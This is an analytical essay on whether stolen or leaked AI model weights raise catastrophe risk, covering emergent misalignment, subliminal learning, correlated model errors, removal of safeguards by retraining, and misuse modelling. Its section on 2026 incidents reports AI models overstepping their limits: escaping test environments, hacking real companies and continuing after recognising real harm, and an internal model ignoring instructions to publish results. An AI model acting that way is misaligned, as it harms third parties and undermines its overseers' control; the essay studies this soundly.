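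In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by varying the learning schedule while training a model on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that learned the data equally well and stayed better aligned. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This partly supports Hubinger, since it suggests that the parent model influences where its descendants go wrong.

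*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data. It finds that retraining increased deception fairly consistently, but the size and nature of the other changes varied a good deal between models. A single misalignment rate can hide these differences. Each combination had only one training run, so the results can't separate the effects of the data from those of chance.

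Chance can have a large effect on the result of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated training runs differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates random choices such as the order of the training data. Yet the variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. The paper measured accuracy, and alignment could vary more or less. Still, if the same recipe gives noticeably different results when repeated, the result depends partly on chance even when a careful holder retrains a stolen model in the developer's own way.

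These experiments also answer the question that Hubinger's commenter asked. People can make an ordinary model misaligned, sometimes with only a narrow set of training data. So a descendant of a developer's safe model may be unsafe, even if the descendant's owner meant no harm. But the experiments give no reason to expect that ordinary retraining would make a dangerous model safe, so failures may pass to descendants more reliably than safety does.

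Distillation links models less closely than copying does. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a "teacher" model with a preference for some animal could pass it on to a "student" through lists of numbers that never mentioned the animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. The students acquired the preference only when they had the same starting weights as the teacher. Hidden traits would therefore spread within a developer's own family of models but not to its rivals' models.

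Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more systematically, mostly with small models from the Pythia family. They trained a teacher model to prefer an animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on those sequences. They then compared the student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students had a higher probability than every control, and how much higher those students typically were than their matched control.

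| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

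Transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student shared an origin, but some occurred between models that didn't. The gap was smaller when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher had more effect than one built from the student's own base model.

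Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they argue that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used no opening instructions. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Still, Nief and colleagues are probably right that the channel is unreliable. They also found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the one used to train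 the student.

A preference for wolves is a much simpler trait than a hidden plan to gain power. These results mean that a rival's model may not be fully independent of the model it was distilled from, but they don't show that dangerous aims would pass to it.

### Models trained separately

Separately trained language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and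 had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. A standard correction is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

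If two models are equally accurate and we count only whether each answer is right or wrong, this is exactly r. Goel and colleagues refined it to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary look at a different architecture suggested that changing the design might not be enough to reverse it.

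*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. It would be a misuse of this figure to apply it to catastrophes, where, if each draw had a 10% chance of failure, it would mean that a second draw added about 2 percentage points of risk instead of the 9 added if failures were independent. A forecasting error is the distance between a forecast and what happened, so an event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors in the same direction. The human figures also don't come from the same 568 questions.

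Failing in the same way is also different from failing at the same time. The sampling argument depends on the second model being safe whenever the first is, so how similar their failures are when both fail is irrelevant. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so for about five in six of the best model's mistakes, some other model had the correct answer. The models' errors were far from independent, but the models often failed on different questions.

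Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview, just as a catastrophe may need only one holder of a model to fail. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 99.7% of applicants would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, only about 80% did, because the models' rankings were partly correlated. Even so, going from one firm to 20 raised the figure from 25% to about 80%. Some of the correlation presumably came from real differences between applicants rather than shared error.

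All these tests concern knowledge or judgement, and misalignment may follow a different pattern. Models could share mistakes about law because they learned from the same texts, while their aims could depend more on the feedback each company gives during later training. Misalignment could also be more widely shared than mistakes, if every company rewards models for completing tasks and they all learn to do so by any means.

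### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are closer to the failures that people worry about. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models that entered real outside systems during tests, which at face value looks like one failure repeated by four developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said its model Muse Spark had exploited a weakness at another company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

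The models may have failed together because their tests were set up alike. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had reached the internet in tests run by the same company, Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the three had "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The exercises instructed models to attack something, and in Anthropic's cases the prompts also set no limits on where to look and wrongly stated that there was no internet access. One contractor's mistake therefore gave several companies' models a chance to do harm, so the results shouldn't count as independent evidence about each company's training. The burst of news in the summer is also weak evidence that the models failed together, since Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed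 its case, and one of the incidents Anthropic found dated from January.

But the shared mistake can't explain every incident. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after exploiting a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that somebody had left open. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given that model internet access on purpose.

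The misconfiguration also doesn't explain why models kept going. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of that defence and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company after recognising that it was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible real harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

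Models from several developers probably share a tendency to pursue a task too far. It is harder to say how strongly their failures are correlated, because we know mainly about the runs that went wrong. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to break-ins, but we don't know in how many of the others the model declined a similar opportunity. Estimating r would require putting different companies' models in the same situation many times and counting how often each one failed. The incidents are also poor evidence of shared hidden aims. In its own cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt at concealment.

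Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident comes closest to such a comparison, although it covers only one company's models. The failure rate fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer models, which suggests that a model's successors will not necessarily behave as it did. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. It is also cautious about the result, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. If the improvement is real, it makes a theft more dangerous in one respect, because the developer can move to the better model while a thief who took Mythos 5 would still have the one that failed most often.

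## Whether a second holder would be less careful than the developer

The sampling argument assumes that a thief would be about as careless as the company that lost the weights. To test this assumption for accidents and misalignment, suppose the thief means no harm and wants the model to follow instructions. The thief could still run a greater risk than the developer, either because the theft did not include some of the developer's protections or because the thief puts less effort into replacing them.

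### Which protections go with the weights

Some protections are part of the model itself. Others are things that the developer does while running it.

| Protection | Does a thief get it? | How easily can the thief lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained values, such as honesty and respect for limits | Yes | Retraining can weaken them, even by accident |
| Absence of dangerous knowledge | Yes, if the developer kept it out of the training data | With a lot of retraining, or by giving the model the information |
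| Trained refusals | Yes | Very easily |
| Monitoring and filters | No | The thief has to build new ones |
| Staged access, where a few testers use the model first | No | The thief has to choose to do it |
| Updates and withdrawal | No | The thief can switch off the stolen copies, but the developer can't |

Trained values matter more than refusals for preventing accidents, because they affect what a model does even when nobody has made a harmful request for it to refuse. For example, they affect whether it breaks into a computer to finish an ordinary task.

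The protections that stay behind when a model is stolen have already mattered. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, quotes OpenAI as saying that it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent for risky actions and misalignment, even during training and evaluation. To respond to such an incident in the same way, a thief with the same model would need similar monitoring and people willing to stop work when it alerted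 them.

The ability to withdraw a model is even harder to replace. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model is open-weight and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. If somebody had stolen that model before then, their copy might still be running.

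A thief also misses later fixes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model helps only the users who choose to install it. A thief doesn't have even that choice, because nobody will send them the corrected version.

### How well protections survive retraining

Even a thief who means no harm has reasons to retrain a stolen model. The model may refuse legitimate security work, or perform badly in the thief's language or on the thief's tasks.

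Refusals are the least durable protection. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. They also report that retraining on common, harmless datasets can weaken safety training unintentionally, which matters more for accidents. A careless holder might skip the tests that a careful one would run after every round of retraining, and assume that the model was as safe as before.

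Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model, seems to hide much of it instead. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who broke leading unlearning methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

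Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

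These results may not carry over to the largest models. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also find that filtering works best for whole technical subjects and gives little lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

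This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a stolen model will stay safe. The most durable protection is a model's lack of dangerous knowledge, but that mainly limits misuse. A model can exceed its instructions without knowing anything about pathogens. However, most of these experiments involve people who are trying to remove a protection, and a well-meaning thief wouldn't want to make the model dishonest or disobedient. The relevant danger is that the thief damages the model's trained values by accident. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow retraining can cause such damage, but they used unusually bad data, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary retraining would do the same to a frontier model.

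*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that this weakness is not unique to models with available weights. The same attack removed safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's own service. This is a fair objection to the idea that secrecy alone protects a model's refusals. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, monitor how the customer uses the altered model and shut it down, none of which it can do after a model is stolen.

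### Why a model that is safe to steal is harder to build

Stein-Perlman claims that a model which "can safely be stolen" is much harder to build than one its developer can deploy safely. This follows partly from logic. If a model is safe in a careless holder's hands, even after retraining, it should also be safe in a careful developer's. But a model that is safe with its developer may not be safe with a thief, because the developer may depend on control techniques that the thief wouldn't use.

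A model that is safe even if stolen is therefore at least as hard to build as one that is safe in the developer's hands. It is *much* harder only if the developer's safety depends heavily on protections that are not stolen with the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 2026, makes claims about both the models and the protections around them. For example, it claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that if a model is misaligned, something will probably prevent a catastrophe. The measures it describes for this include monitoring, isolated test environments, human and automated checks on code, and the security of the weights themselves.

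A theft would affect these claims differently. For hidden misalignment in all of a model's behaviour, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe. Most of its confidence comes from the model itself, which a thief would also have. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, Anthropic considers prevention likely, so a thief who didn't rebuild those measures would lose more protection. Stein-Perlman's inference is therefore stronger for models with occasional faults than for models that are thoroughly trustworthy or thoroughly hostile.

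### How careful the leading developers are

If developers made little use of their protections, a thief operating without them would not be much less careful. But in 2026, OpenAI several times accepted delay or extra cost for safety. In early August, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. When OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

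Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the company had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but it did not stay reliably within its limits. Customers would presumably have liked the added persistence. This is good evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product because of the sort of fault that matters for accidents.

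Anthropic has also held models back. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and in July 2026 it used its most capable model only internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that chief executive Dario Amodei counts the Mythos delay among decisions that show the company's commitment to safety, and agrees that those decisions came at substantial cost.

Jain was describing OpenAI's standard for models that it releases to users, but a company may still use a model it doesn't release, and a misaligned model can do harm from inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal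 use. No law required the withdrawal, and an employee said it had slowed the company's own work. But OpenAI didn't tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks later, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics.

The clearest evidence for the sampling view is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that unilateral commitment. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change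 by someone who takes significant responsibility for it, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

This is close to the sampling argument's claim that competition makes developers behave alike. But the same policy treats theft as dangerous because some holders would be less careful than others. Under it, companies should secure their most advanced models against the strongest attackers who are not under a credible safety regime, while developers who are under one would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This distinction would be unnecessary if every possible holder were equally careless.

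Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a different reason to doubt that developers' care makes much difference. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They also did not think Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report.

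A stolen model has the same limitations as the original. So if Jurkovic and colleagues are right, a model stolen in July 2026 would probably not have caused a catastrophe through misalignment, even under a careless holder, and the sampling argument was roughly correct on this point for models of that time. But limited capability is a temporary protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the risk from those models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safety will depend on their alignment and on the operator's precautions, many of which a thief would lack.

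The leading developers don't all behave alike either. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The sampling argument is about haste, and these companies are certainly in a hurry. But equally hasty companies can pose different risks, because a company can scale up as fast as possible while still monitoring its models, limiting what they can access and withdrawing any that misbehave.

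### What other holders might do

Thieves don't publish safety reports, so the closest visible comparison is with developers who publish their weights. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten popular model families from 2025, one from each of ten developers. They counted how much each said about choosing training data for safety:

| Amount of documentation | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
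| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| None | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) |

Reports of other protections were even rarer. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone had retrained it to be harmful. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Several offered separate filtering models, but users can leave those out. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have taken precautions without reporting them, so these counts are better evidence of how open developers are about safety than of how safe their models are.

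Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it gave wider access and then published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that the company could not take the weights back, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Both companies decided to take more care because they knew that a release was irreversible, but nobody gets to make that decision when weights leak.

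People who download open models are often less cautious than the developers. Casper and colleagues report that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Many probably just found the refusals annoying, but this shows that holders do remove protections when they can. For now, running or retraining the largest models takes more computing power and expertise than most people have, which limits how many careless holders a leak would create.

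A government is a more likely thief, and it might be fairly careful. It would have the money to monitor the model and a strong interest in controlling it, since a model that disobeyed orders would be little use. But it would lack the staff who trained the model, and perhaps the records of how it misbehaved in tests. A government that steals a model because it is behind in a race also has a reason to use it quickly. So the risk from its copy might be close to the risk from the developer's or several times higher, and there is little direct evidence either way.

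Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely than keeping a model closed, so they leave that risk out of their framework. This supports the sampling argument only weakly, because if today's models are too limited to cause such a catastrophe whoever holds them, we wouldn't expect to see a difference between careful and careless holders yet. The framework does list accidental damage to safety training as a risk of open weights, and in a more capable model such damage could lead to loss of control.

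### The same leak from two developers

Suppose that a thief has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe through an accident or misalignment. One developer has reduced its own chance to 5% through careful monitoring and limits on what the model can do, which the thief lacks. Another developer is as careless as the thief and also has a 30% chance. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how much the risk added by a leak depends on whether the developer is as careless as the thief. The table gives the total risk after a leak, with the amount the thief adds in brackets.

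| Correlation of failures, r | Developer 5%, thief 30% | Both 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5% (28.5 points) | 51.0% (21.0 points) |
| 0.2 | 31.5% (26.5 points) | 46.8% (16.8 points) |
| 0.35 | 30.0% (25.0 points) | 43.7% (13.7 points) |
| 0.9 | Impossible | 32.1% (2.1 points) |

If the developer is careful, the leak makes a catastrophe at least six times as likely, and the correlation hardly matters. It matters a great deal if the developer is careless. In that case, if the two holders run the same model in much the same way, r might be as high as 0.9. The leak would then add only about two points, and the sampling argument would be right.

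A careful developer is still better for the world, but a leak can cancel most of the benefit. If the weights are secure, cutting the developer's risk from 30% to 5% lowers the total by 25 percentage points. If the weights leak and r would have been 0.9 between two careless holders, the same improvement lowers the total from about 32% to no less than 30%. Stein-Perlman's claim that "approximately nothing else matters" is closest to literally true in this situation.

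The result changes if the developer's improvement is in the weights themselves, so that a thief gets it too. Suppose the developer cut its risk to 5% by giving the model better values, and those values survive well enough after the theft that the thief's risk is also 5%. Even if the failures are independent, the total risk after a leak would be just under 10%, instead of 30% or more. A developer that expects a theft therefore reduces the total risk much more by making the model itself safer than by cutting its own risk by the same amount through monitoring.

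## Deliberate misuse by additional holders

An additional holder can also cause a catastrophe on purpose. This risk depends mainly on the holder's intentions. Good alignment in the original model offers limited protection, because the new holder can retrain it.

A developer that sells access to a model refuses some people, who could use the model if it leaked. They fall outside the distribution that the sampling argument describes, and they have the strongest reason to want a copy that nobody monitors.

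In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had run Claude from their own copy of the weights, Anthropic would probably never have known about the misuse.

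A model's good safety record with its developer is some evidence that it won't cause accidents if it is stolen, but a year without misuse behind the developer's filters is little evidence of what a terrorist would do without them. Misusers' results can still be correlated, because they all depend on what the model can do. If it is too weak to help with a certain kind of attack, it won't help anyone who tries to use it for that.

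### The four factors of expected harm

Risk analysts often break down the expected harm from misuse like this:

Expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first used crime statistics, case studies and expert advice to estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI of a given ability, measured by two sets of hacking tasks. They treated an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so a little help with several steps can greatly raise the overall chance of success.

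With the best AI of October 2025, estimated yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from amateur phishing rose the most. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per actor was never the largest factor. AI generally increased both the number of attacks (actors multiplied by attempts per actor) and their probability of success.

The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The estimators also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages, so the two falls may be weak evidence about real attackers.

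Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

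Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They counted only economic damage, left out defenders' responses and did not model rare, extreme attacks separately. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that AI helps ordinary criminals in several ways at once than as evidence about catastrophe.

It also leaves out the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which is the factor a leak would change most directly. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use all of the AI's abilities. They note that one could multiply the result by this probability, but they omit it because determined people can already get around the safeguards of leading models.

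How much a leak adds to misuse depends on how much misuse the developer's safeguards were preventing. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. If the safeguards stop 95% of them, 50 get through, and a leak that reached all 1,000 would multiply the number of misusers by 20. If the safeguards stop only 20%, 800 people are already misusing the model, and the same leak would increase that number by a quarter. Someone who thinks safeguards prevent little misuse therefore has good reason to think leaks would add little, but that reason would weaken if safeguards improved.

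### More attackers or better attackers

A leak can add attackers, or it can make existing attackers more capable. Suppose there are 20 criminals who each make five attempts a year. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 20 | 5 | 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
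| Twice as many actors | 40 | 5 | 10% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Each attempt twice as likely to succeed | 20 | 5 | 20% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 20% | $1 million | $40 million |

Together, the two changes add $30 million. The extra actors alone would have added $10 million, as would the extra skill alone. The remaining $10 million arises only because the new actors are also more capable.

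But newcomers are unlikely to be as good as experienced criminals. If the leak instead attracted 200 amateurs who each made two attempts, with a 1% chance of success and $100,000 of damage per success, they would add only $400,000 in expected damage. Ten times as many people would then raise the expected harm by 4%, so the number of downloads is a poor guide to the danger.

For a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success matters more than average yearly losses. Fifty independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 39% chance of at least one success. Doubling the number of attempts raises this to 63%, and doubling the chance of success per attempt raises it to 64%. When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, having twice as many attackers therefore adds about as much risk as having attackers who are twice as likely to succeed.

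Ten thousand people who want to carry out a mass-casualty attack but have no chance of succeeding add nothing to the risk. If a model gave each of them one chance in 100,000, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. The worst leak would therefore be of a model that makes such an attack possible for people who otherwise couldn't attempt it.

### States, criminal groups and opportunists

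AI companies' safety policies often describe potential attackers with terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Two companies can then seem to measure the same risk while imagining quite different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes rating an attacker at one of four or five levels on each of six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time.

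Zhang works through the examples of a small criminal group that wants money and a radicalised graduate researcher working alone. The table compares them with an actor at the highest levels, where a major state agency would fall.

| | State agency | Small criminal group | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 or more | 5 | 1 |
| Money | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million | Under $1,000 |
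| Time | Over six months | One day to a week | One to six months |
| Knowledge of the field | Mastery | Basic | Graduate training |
| Facilities | Large and permanent | Rented infrastructure and commercial hacking tools | Shared university laboratory |

A state that steals a model probably already has hackers and weapons scientists, so the model mainly makes them faster or more effective. It may also let the state do things that used to require too many people, such as reading everyone's messages. The theft hardly changes the number of hostile actors, because a government that steals AI models was presumably hostile already.

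Criminal groups mostly want to be paid, which gives them a reason to limit the damage. AI helps them attack more victims with the same staff. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. This case is hard to reconcile with the estimates from 2025 that the number of attempts per actor matters little, although a single case doesn't show how common such operations are.

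Opportunists are the largest group and the least capable. Many are also impatient. Among 272 terrorist cases in the United States with usable information on timing, about one in five involved no more than ten days of planning. Most opportunists have little money. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Very few groups have had both that much money and a wish to kill indiscriminately. A leaked model is most worrying if it can replace some of the expertise that groups previously had to buy.

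Opportunists are also the least able to steal a model. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company notes that the people a model would help most with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft of weights. They would get a frontier model only if somebody more capable stole it and passed it on, or if an insider released it.

A holder also needs computing power, but this can be stolen too. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. Such theft helps organised groups more than amateurs, and it is easier with a small model than with one that needs a large cluster of expensive chips.

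### A secret theft and a public file

If one state steals a model and keeps it secret, the leak adds one holder. The state may be very capable and may do great harm through surveillance, espionage or weapons research. But it has territory, officials and an economy to lose, so other countries can try to deter it. It also has reason to keep the model from people who might use it against the state.

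When somebody posts the weights publicly, the number of holders may rise by thousands. Most will do nothing harmful, and most of the rest will be incompetent. The danger comes from the few who want to cause mass death. Nobody can identify them in advance, and threats may not deter them. For a biological attack that one person might carry out, a public leak is probably much worse than a secret theft. For tasks that need a large organisation, such as surveillance of a whole population, a secret theft may do nearly as much damage as a public leak.

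A secret copy may not stay with its first holder. Banerjee suggests that a state might sell a stolen model to other states for $100 million or more, though he doubts it would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. Activists who believe AI should be free to all might also steal a model to publish it. He thinks this very unlikely, because they could break into a leading company only if AI had made attack far easier than defence. A spy or disloyal employee can also leak the state's own copy, and the original developer can't inspect the security of the building where it is kept.

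### Help from open-weight models

Open-weight models provide the best available evidence of what attackers would do with leaked weights, because anyone can already run them without supervision. This evidence is much better for hacking than for biology.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

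Kimi K3 was further behind on the most severe kind of software attack, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. It succeeded in none of 41 tests, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable on long tasks than earlier open-weight models, but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set.

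By October, a different open-weight model could do work more obviously useful to criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before most users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Somebody else had already found the flaws it exploited.

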